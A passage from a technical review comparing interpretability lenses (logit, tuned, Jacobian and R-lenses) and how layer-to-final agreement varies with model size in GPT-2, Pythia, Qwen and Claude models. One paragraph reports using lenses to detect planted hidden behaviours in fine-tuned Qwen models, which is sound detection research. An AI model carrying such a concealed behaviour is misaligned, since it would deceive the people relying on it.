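so the distance from the end of each curve is the quantity to compare across sizes. The lower variance of the tuned lens matters here as well. The logit lens differs from model to model for reasons specific to each training run, so a trend across three or four sizes could easily be an accident of those runs.

### Linear shortcuts in four sizes of GPT-2

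Yom Din and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, with a simpler tool. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, picked one random position in each, and recorded the vector at every layer. Ordinary linear regression then gave the matrix that best predicts the final vector from an earlier one:

choose A to minimize the sum of ‖A h(ℓ) − h(L)‖²

The regression fits the whole final vector, including the parts with little effect on the prediction, and uses no added constant or KL loss. It needs much less computation than training a tuned lens. In both GPT-2 and BERT, matrices fitted between pairs of intermediate layers also explained more of the variance in the later vector than the unchanged earlier vector did. In BERT, the unchanged vector failed almost completely between most layers.

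The regression also improved predictions. In the 48-layer GPT-2, its top token matched the final layer's at 28% to 45% of positions in early layers, and its match rate stayed more than 20 percentage points above direct decoding's until layer 44. On BERT, direct decoding's match rate was close to zero for the first ten layers. A person checked the top five tokens at every BERT layer for 50 sentences and judged 85.4% of the regression's candidates grammatically plausible, compared with 52.8% for direct decoding.

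In the early layers of GPT-2, the regression's top token was among the final layer's ten most probable tokens 62% to 82% of the time. This test is much easier than top-10 overlap, because only one token has to be on the list, and a comma or "the" will be on many lists. Yom Din and colleagues compared the regression with direct decoding but not with always guessing the same token, so it's hard to say how much of the 62% to 82% reflects anything about the sentence.

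They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 models with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and the curves largely overlapped when plotted by relative depth. This suggests that the 48-layer model took roughly four times as many layers as the 12-layer model to reach a given level of agreement, and had roughly four times as many left after that. The curves for the two sizes of BERT did not overlap.

This comparison may slightly understate how early larger models reach agreement, because the regression's estimates should be noisier for them. With 9,000 examples, it has about 12 examples per input dimension in the smallest GPT-2 and fewer than 6 in the largest. The maps carry over to other text fairly well. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, top-1 agreement in the 24-layer GPT-2 fell by 5.5% to 8% relative to its original level.

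The regression improved early exit modestly. With a target of 95% agreement, it let the 24-layer GPT-2 skip 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for direct decoding.

### Can a trained map create the agreement it measures?

A translator trained to match the final layer could itself perform some of the later layers' computation. In the GPT-2 Medium example, "Poland" was the top token until a feedforward network changed the prediction to "Warsaw". A single matrix could make the same change by mapping each country's direction onto that of its capital. The tuned lens would then show "Warsaw" in layers where the model had only reached "Poland". Barez and colleagues warn that the learned transformations may obscure intermediate steps in this way, and they cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

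A translator's size limits how many lookups it can store, such as turning "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same matrix must also serve every text, and one that always made that substitution would do badly wherever "Poland" was the right continuation. *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) cut the translators' parameters by more than 95% and kept the match with the final output, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A translator that small can still store some lookups, but most of the agreement it recovers must come from fairly simple changes of format.

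A lens can also score well by guessing common tokens. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes an attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens, which relies on average causal effects instead of training to match the output. One apparent success in that attempt came from guessing common tokens. Across 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, and the top five were all filler such as commas and spaces.

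The same doubt applies to the frequent tokens that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers with the tuned lens but not with the logit lens. They interpret these tokens as the model's own early guesses and ran two controls to rule out an artifact of training.

In the first, they compared the average probability of each vocabulary token under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer of Pythia-6.9B. The two matched even in early layers, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens doesn't inflate frequent tokens. But training pushes towards this match whatever the layer contains. If each token's logit had its own adjustable constant, the slope of the loss with respect to that constant would be

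average lens probability of the token − average final probability of the token

and training would stop only when this reached zero. The tuned lens adds its constant to the vector and not to the logits, so the match is only approximate, but even a translator that ignored the vector altogether would be pushed in this direction.

In the second, more informative control, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens and cut the weight of "the" in the loss to a thousandth, about that of a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so the lens doesn't rank it highly merely because training rewarded it so often. But the other frequent tokens kept their full weight. If frequent tokens lie in similar directions in the unembedding, a translator that learned to raise "of" and "and" would also raise "the".

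They also point out that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, even though the loss is the same at every layer. That fits their account, but it fits equally well with a lens that predicts common words whenever it can't extract a better prediction from the vector. The safest reading is that frequent tokens are the best prediction a linear map can make from an early vector. Whether the model itself is "guessing" at that stage remains open.

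This matters for measuring agreement because a constant guess sets a baseline above zero. The best constant lens gives every position the average final distribution, and its expected divergence is

average of KL( p(L) ‖ average p(L) ) = entropy of the average distribution − average entropy

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the average distribution has an entropy of 7 nats and the individual predictions average 2, a lens that ignores the text entirely scores 5 nats. Only the improvement on that figure is evidence of information in the layer. The baseline also varies between models, since a more confident model has lower average entropy and so a higher constant-guess divergence.

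Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They looked for the direction in the residual stream whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. To erase a direction, they set the vector's component along it to its average over the data. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the components along the ten most important directions with values from other texts. The resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output were somewhat more similar in direction for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

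This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on features the model ignores. It doesn't answer the frequency question, because setting a component to its average can't reveal anything about the part of the output that was already constant.

Gupta and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They took a layer's vector from a question whose answer is "positive" or "negative" and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch happened close to where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens met this strict criterion well after the switch, because in the middle layers it also ranked invalid options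 such as "neutral" near the top.

The saturation layer can also be checked against a measurement from training. For Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues recorded how early in training the model settled on its answer to each of many test questions. On all 11 tasks, questions it settled later in training also tended to take more layers under the tuned lens. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens on eight tasks and with the logit lens on the other three. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so under the logit lens the questions settled later in training tended to take fewer layers.

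Some results count against the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to turn pieces of a small Pythia model's weights into lists of tokens, and scored each list by how similar its words were to one another. On one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.075 and the tuned lens 0.124. On random matrices, they scored 0.070 and 0.116. The tuned lens therefore scored higher on random matrices than the logit lens did on real weights, and most of its apparent advantage came from the translator. The researchers noted much less improvement in larger models, where both lenses did poorly.

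For some purposes, the uncorrected readout is more relevant. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector would best change the output. The logit lens found the best layer, or nearly the best, for four of five kinds of fact, and the tuned lens did so for one. The added vector works through the model's own unembedding, which the logit lens also uses.

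Tuned-lens results are good evidence that a layer contains information in linear form. Agreement between the first few layers and the final layer means little unless it is compared with a constant-guess baseline. Neither the tuned lens nor the logit lens reliably shows the steps the model took to reach its answer.

### What the correction maps look like

To study the translators, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same 226-million-token dataset and settings for each model. They wrote each translator's matrix as the identity plus a correction, so a correction of zero gives the logit lens.

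Singular value decomposition splits such a correction into input directions, each with a strength. Lombardo and colleagues kept the strongest 5% to 15% of directions at each layer and measured how closely they aligned with those of the next layer, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Alignment rose over the first layers, stayed roughly level through the middle, and fell towards the end. They divided each model into these three phases and measured top-1 agreement in each.

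| Phase | Average share of depth | Top-1 agreement, trained lens | Top-1 agreement, logit lens | Layers gained per extra layer (Qwen2.5 / OLMo2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | about 0.20 to 0.35 | about 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.26 |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 0.56 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Last | 21% | above 0.56 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.11 |

In the first four fifths of the network, the logit lens misses most of what a linear map can recover. In the last phase, the layers' updates grow up to tenfold and concentrate on fewer directions, and the gap between the logit lens and the linear map begins to narrow. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the model converting its answer into the form that the unembedding requires.

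The phases call for some caution because the method places one boundary in each half of the network and so always returns three, although the rise, plateau and fall did fit most of the curves well. The strong directions in the correction are those where the format needs a large change. They don't include all the directions that carry the prediction, because information already in the final format needs no correction and so doesn't show up in the matrix. Lombardo and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. These limits don't affect the difference in agreement between the two lenses, which comes directly from their predictions.

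The last column matters for scale because most of the extra layers in deeper models go to the middle phase, while the last phase stays about the same length. If the last phase takes seven layers, the logit lens's output starts to become readable at a relative depth of 0.75 in a 28-layer model and 0.89 in a 64-layer model. The logit lens would therefore show the larger model's intermediate layers agreeing with its final layer at a later relative depth, even if both models held the answer in some linear form at the same relative depth.

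## Does a correction based on causal effect find the same thing?

A trained lens finds whatever in a layer's vector best predicts the final output, which may not be what the later layers use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a correction that involves no training on the output, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the vector would change what the model produces, at the same position and at later ones. In the paper's comparison, the J-lens agreed with the model's final prediction less than the logit lens or the tuned lens did through most of the network, but it was the best of the three at naming concepts the model computes on the way to an answer.

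### Nudging a vector and following the effect

Add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers carry the change forward and attention spreads it, so the final-layer vector shifts at t and at the positions after it. If δ is small enough, the shift at position t′ is proportional to it:

change in h(L, t′) ≈ [∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix as wide as the residual stream. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate at the final layer per unit of change in one coordinate at layer ℓ.

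The Jacobian differs from text to text. A nudge towards "spider" might raise "eight" in one context and "web" in another. Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts to keep only what a direction generally disposes the model to say. They used a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

J(ℓ) = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

JLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. With only ten passages, their lens already beat the other two at finding intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code also departs slightly from the formula. It skips the first 16 positions, which have unusual statistics, and sums over t′ where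 the formula averages. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing only rescales the matrix, and the normalization removes the scale.

Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the Jacobian at the same position is the identity plus the response of the later layers to the nudge. The logit lens is therefore right about small changes if the later layers add the same thing with or without the nudge, which is nearly true when few layers remain. In the earlier two-entry example, where an intermediate layer stores its entries in reverse order, the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them back, so the J-lens would restore the prediction without any training.

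It differs from the tuned lens in two other ways. One is the later positions. In a 128-token passage, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions have t′ = t. The other is that the J-lens has no constant term. If f stands for the remaining layers and μ for the average vector at layer ℓ, the first-order approximation is

f(h) ≈ [f(μ) − J μ] + J h

and the J-lens keeps only J h. The constant in the bracket, which the tuned lens can learn, would supply much of the model's average output, including its most common words. Some of the J-lens's disagreement with the final distribution therefore probably comes from leaving this term out.

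### From noise to concepts to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth, so the boundaries they report are accurate to about four percentage points at best. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise for roughly the first third of the network. Between about 38% and 92% of depth, they name concepts related to what the model is working on. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce. The share of positions where the lens's top tokens include the model's own prediction is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle, and jumps at the end.

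In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the "ook" of "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens token across a range of layers, and only the final layers showed "edly". The result was similar for Claude Opus 4.5 on ( 4 + 17 ) × 2 + 7. 21 reached first place at around 71% of depth, 42 did so about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

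The layers that showed "orange" would all have failed a test of top-1 agreement. Correcting the format would not turn "orange" into "edly", because they are different pieces of information, and the vector may well hold both. Low agreement can therefore mean that the strongest content a lens finds in a layer concerns something other than the next token, which is a third possibility besides missing information and a different format.

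To check that the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

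A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the next token. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens also shows only part of what is in a layer. The about 25 directions active at once never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

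### The same layers under three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses systematically on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The sets covered two-step facts, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, translation between languages, and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. A lens recovered a concept at k if it ranked the concept among its top k tokens at any layer. The score combined the results for many values of k, and a score of 1 meant that the concept always ranked first.

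The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on the two-step facts and the evoked ideas, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens scored lower than both, and recovered almost nothing on the evoked ideas and the rhymes. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so training the lens to match the next-token distribution did little to make it rank the concept highly.

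Measured by agreement with the final distribution, the order reverses.

| Comparison by Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intermediate concepts | best | second | worst |
| KL divergence from the final distribution | highest through most of the network | in between | lowest at every layer |

On one question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed the last two but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of depth onwards. On this prompt, the tuned lens would therefore place the saturation layer at 38% of depth and the J-lens would place it considerably later, for the same weights and the same text. Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of token is due and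 then ranks the most likely token of that kind first. If so, it may have got "red" right at 38% partly because red is a common colour.

They chose the prompts for this side-by-side display to illustrate such failures, so the six sets are better evidence that the tuned lens skips steps. Even that test favours the J-lens, because it counts only concepts that differ from the output and accepts a hit at any layer, which helps a lens whose top tokens keep changing. The interventions don't have this problem. On the two-step facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models. Barez and colleagues conclude that the two older lenses are largely useless for interventions. That seems too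 strong, because removing their directions still had about half the effect, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves found the logit lens quite useful in practice.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses directly with one another. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the tuned lens's learned constant, and without it the KL divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths, so its early agreement would be little more than a constant guess. This may not hold for every model, because the lenses that Lombardo and colleagues trained on other models matched the final top token in the first phase more often than always guessing one token would.

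The distinction matters little for early exit, because stopping at a layer whose readout is "Mars" produces the wrong word no matter how well that layer can be decoded. It matters more when comparing models of different sizes. If a larger model uses more of its layers for intermediate steps, its agreement under the J-lens will stay low through more layers, even if those layers are no harder to decode than a smaller model's.

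### Why averaging Jacobians works

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in four open models, the average of many Jacobians does not resemble any one of them. There are two explanations for why the average is still informative.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect it to linear regression. Treat the average final vector over present and later positions as a function f of the intermediate vector h. The matrix that best predicts f(h) from h in the least-squares sense, with a constant allowed, is Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹. A result from statistics, Stein's lemma, states that if h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

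average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Suppose h is a single number and the later layers cube it. The slope at any point is 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always +1 or −1, with equal odds, the average slope is still 3 but the regression slope is 1, because cubing leaves both values unchanged.

Under the Gaussian assumption, a correction based on causal effects and one based on correlations would be the same, apart from the constant. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two corrections could also differ because the final vector depends on other positions in the text as well as on h. Those positions influence h too, so a regression picks up some of their effect,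 whereas the Jacobian holds them fixed.

Ostrow and colleagues offer a different explanation, which doesn't require a Gaussian distribution. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors:

‖J v‖ = (average size of the response) × (consistency across later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

Both consistencies run from 0 to 1. If a direction moves the final vector by 1 unit, but one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, its average effect is zero. A direction that always moves the final vector by 0.3 units the same way has an average effect of 0.3. The J-lens therefore favours content with a lasting and uniform effect, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from word to word, such as part of speech. The formula does not include how much a direction varies, which is consistent with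 the small share of variance that Gurnee and colleagues found.

They measured the three factors at the middle layer of four open models. The leading J-lens directions scored highest on each factor, and the scores declined steadily down the ranking. Scores for directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis followed their ranking much less closely. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the hidden variables ranked in the order the theory predicts in nearly every run. The evidence from language models is more limited because it comes from one dataset and one layer per model.

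The averaging also helps explain why the J-lens agrees poorly with the final layer. Much of what determines the next token is specific to the context and matters only briefly, and averaging removes it.

Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions dominate the average. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of pairs accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. They also counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, had the word that actually came next as their top token.

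| Pairs used in the average (Qwen3-8B) | Places showing the concept | Final layers matching the next word |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Same-position effects alone recover over 90% of the full lens's concept count, so most of what the J-lens finds in this model doesn't depend on later positions. The last column shows that the J-lens matches the next word in only about one of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. This figure mixes accuracy with agreement, because a position where the model itself predicts the wrong word will usually count as zero. Yan and colleagues describe their work as still in progress, and the whole table comes from one model.

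### The noisy first third

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the J-lens finds so little in early layers. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they hold such content but the lens fails to decode it.

One experiment suggests that something in the model changes at around 38% of depth. The experiment replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the change isn't an artifact of the lens. It shows that the model settles on one interpretation at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold decodable content.

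Yan and colleagues give a reason to doubt the lens. A single matrix can't reproduce the nonlinearity of the remaining layers, and the average Jacobian also differs from the best matrix when the vectors aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

The R-lens is meant to reduce the errors that build up over many layers. It changes only how derivatives pass backwards through the network, and keeps the J-lens's formula and the model's forward computation. It treats the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear factor in each feedforward network as constants, and where two signals multiply, it splits the credit evenly between them. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens ranked "Japan" highly at layer 2, while the J-lens did so only at layer 14. In nearly every model tested, removing the R-lens's directions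 for such concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's directions did.

So at least some of the early noise comes from the J-lens. It is less clear how much information the early layers hold. "Japan" at layer 2 could reflect a simple association with the word "sushi", which the model may look up long before it combines the country with the request for a capital. Such an early readout is evidence of information the model uses for its prediction, but the prediction itself may form much later.

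Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines a similar backward pass with weights fitted on questions whose intermediate steps are known. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with planted hidden behaviours. They used each lens to decode the changes in the model's weights and checked how highly it ranked a word for the behaviour. The J-lens gave a better median rank over the layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings. The J-lens evidently has biases of its own, though this test doesn't show whether the backward pass or the fitted weights did more to correct them.

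### What the causal lenses show about size

None of these studies measures whether intermediate layers agree with the final layer earlier in larger models under the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structures they found scale, or whether small models have them.

Their results do contain some hints. When they told Claude models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept tended to appear in the readout more often in larger models. Swaps also succeeded more often in Sonnet than in Haiku, though not more often in Opus than in Sonnet. If each of the 50 questions counts once, swaps succeeded on 27 in Haiku and 35 in Sonnet, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic has not published parameter counts for these models, so one can't plot either result against size.

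Ostrow and colleagues found that the three factors declined much faster down the ranking in Qwen3-14B, the larger of the open models they tested. They suggest that larger models may confine consistent, long-lasting content to fewer directions, but they did not study how this varies with model size.

The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size, up to a model with 284 billion parameters. This may be because errors in the J-lens accumulate over more layers in deeper models. If so, the J-lens would make a larger model's early layers appear to hold less information than a smaller model's, even if both held the same information.

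## Within one model family, do larger models reach agreement at an earlier fraction of their depth?

Models from one family usually share a basic design and much of their training data, so comparing them is the best available way to isolate the effect of size. None of the several such comparisons shows larger models reliably reaching agreement at an earlier relative depth. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the smallest model tested reaches agreement earliest. In Pythia, whether larger models reach agreement earlier or later depends on how common the words are.

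### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

Hu and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At each size they tested a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The texts came from three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. HellaSwag consists of everyday descriptions that need a sensible continuation, GSM8K of grade-school maths problems, and AIME24 of problems from a high-school maths contest.

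For each model they looked for the effective depth, the layer where it passes from computing its prediction to refining it. They used two thresholds with the logit lens:

- the layer where the KL divergence from the final distribution drops below half of its maximum
- the layer where top-5 overlap with the final distribution first exceeds 0.3

These are the relative depths for the instruction-tuned models, with the three benchmarks in the order above.

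| Model | Layers | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.79 / 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.85 / 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.95 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.95 |

The 1.5B model reaches both thresholds earliest on all three benchmarks. Above that size there is no clear trend. The larger models reach the overlap threshold at about 0.96 of their depth, and the fraction at which they reach the KL threshold falls at 14B before rising again.

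An overlap of 0.3 is also a low threshold, since the two top-five lists then share an average of 1.5 tokens, yet the three larger models reach it only in their last few layers. Some of this delay comes from the logit lens, because the trained lenses of Lombardo and colleagues matched the final top token far more often in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 models.

Converting the ratios into layers remaining shows whether the larger models nevertheless have more layers to spare.

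| Model | Layers remaining, KL threshold | Layers remaining, overlap threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6 / 5 / 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| 7B | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| 14B | 7 / 6 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| 32B | 3 / 5 / 5 | 2 / 3 / 3 |

Measured by overlap, larger Qwen2.5 models don't reach agreement at an earlier fraction of their depth. The 32B model has 36 more layers than the 1.5B model, but fewer layers remain after it reaches the threshold. Measured by KL, the 14B model has one more layer remaining than the 1.5B model on every benchmark, while the 32B model has fewer, the same number or one more, depending on the benchmark. So with the model's own unembedding, early exit can skip hardly any more layers in a larger Qwen2.5 model than in a smaller one.

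### The step between two 28-layer models

The biggest change in the overlap column, from 0.86 to 0.96, occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models. Both have 28 layers, so added layers can't explain it. The obvious candidate explanation is width, since the 7B model has 28 attention heads per layer and the 1.5B model has 12.

The step is less certain than it looks from the instruction-tuned models alone. On HellaSwag, the overlap threshold comes three layers later in the 7B model for the instruction-tuned pair, two layers later for the reasoning-trained pair and one layer later for the base pair (at these two sizes, the base models are versions specialized in mathematics). On AIME24, the threshold comes at the same layer in both reasoning-trained models. It doesn't come earlier in the 7B model for any of the nine combinations of version and benchmark, but all the versions descend from the same two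 pretrained models, so this is closer to one observation than to nine.

The comparison is also confounded because the 1.5B model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices and the 7B model doesn't. Lopardo and colleagues compared a similar pair from the next generation, Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), which both have 36 layers. Under the tuned lens, the smaller model started about 25 bits of KL divergence from its final distribution and the larger one about 12, and the two curves converged only later in the network.

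A gap like that would distort the half-maximum rule. Under the rule, the tied model would count as having reached agreement at 12.5 bits, half its 25-bit maximum, which is roughly the divergence the untied model has at its input. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens and Hu and colleagues the logit lens, so the numbers don't apply to Qwen2.5. Still, part of the difference between the 1.5B and 7B models could come from tying rather than size.

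### What stays stable

Hu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the ratio of effective depth to total depth "remains stable" as models grow. They base this mainly on a third measure, the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the residual stream it adds to. The similarity is negative when the layer partly erases what is already in the stream and positive when it reinforces it. In these models it is mostly negative in the first half of the network and turns positive past the middle, and they take the point where it turns positive as the effective depth.

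For the instruction-tuned models, the turning point averages 0.69, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.70 of total depth across the three benchmarks, from the smallest model to the largest, so size makes no consistent difference. Because this fraction is roughly constant, the number of layers after the turning point grows, from 11 in the 1.5B model to 20 in the 32B model on HellaSwag. Hu and colleagues infer that larger models contain more layers that contribute little. Their other tests, adapted from Csordás, Manning and Potts, include skipping layers and also gave similar profiles at every size.

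The cosine measure doesn't measure agreement, because it uses neither the unembedding nor the final prediction. The 7B model switches from erasing to reinforcing at about 0.69 of its depth, but its logit-lens readout has little in common with its output until 0.96. For the logit lens, Hu and colleagues report "a mild increasing trend in ratio for larger models". The abstract therefore doesn't show that agreement arrives at a constant relative depth.

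"Mild" seems right, given how noisy the thresholds are. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable, and one of their results shows the problem. For the reasoning-trained 1.5B model on GSM8K, the KL threshold falls at the second layer, a ratio of 0.07. The same rule gives that model a ratio of 0.75 on HellaSwag, and the overlap measure gives it 0.86 on GSM8K. The divergence probably peaked at the first layer, dipped below half of that peak and then rose again, which would satisfy the rule long before the model's predictions had settled. A smaller dip could shift other entries by a few layers without looking wrong, and that shift would be as large as the effect in question.

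### Easy and hard predictions

Hu and colleagues found no systematic effect of task difficulty on effective depth. The 14B instruction-tuned model, for example, reaches the overlap threshold at the same layer on all three benchmarks. Reasoning training made no consistent difference either. The researchers suggest that models with this training do better because they reason over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

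However, their values average over all the tokens in an answer, many of which are easy even when the problem is hard. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing a single token. Each prompt tells a short family story and stops just before the word for how two people are related. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the missing word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael is "daughter". Each story links two to ten relationships in a chain.

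In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of chain length. In the largest ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the rise began several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. So a larger model may reach easy answers at an earlier layer without reaching hard ones any earlier, and averaging over a whole answer would hide this difference.

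Curth and colleagues also compared sizes within GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama and two generations of Qwen, up to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, words for family relations received most of the probability under the logit lens from around two thirds of the way through the layers. The exact point varied between families but was consistent within each, except in Pythia, where the models followed no steady order. It came latest in Qwen2.5, which fits the high ratios Hu and colleagues found.

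This is reasonable evidence that relative depth changes little with size within a model family, although it concerns something weaker than agreement. Curth and colleagues summed the probabilities of 14 family words, and a layer can give nearly all its probability to those words but still rank "sister" first where the final layer ranks "daughter" first.

### Common and rare words in Pythia

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that difficulty changes the answer. It tests five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a pure copying task. The prompt lists 16 random words (a five-word prefix, a target and ten fillers) and then repeats the prefix, so the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one band of frequency in the training data, and the main bands have the same mix of word lengths,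 so only the rarity of the words changes from band to band.

Makou and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the relative depth at which the output distribution converges to the final prediction. Rare words converged later in every model. The delay below, in layers, is the difference in relative depth between the earliest and latest bands multiplied by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Mean convergence depth | Earliest to latest band | Delay in layers | Delay under the tuned lens (share of depth) |
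|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.4 | 0.073 |
| 160M | 12 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.80 | 1.1 | 0.055 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.88 | 3.6 | 0.152 |
| 1B | 16 | 0.73 | 0.68–0.78 | 1.6 | 0.138 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.73 | 0.61–0.90 | 7.0 | 0.209 |

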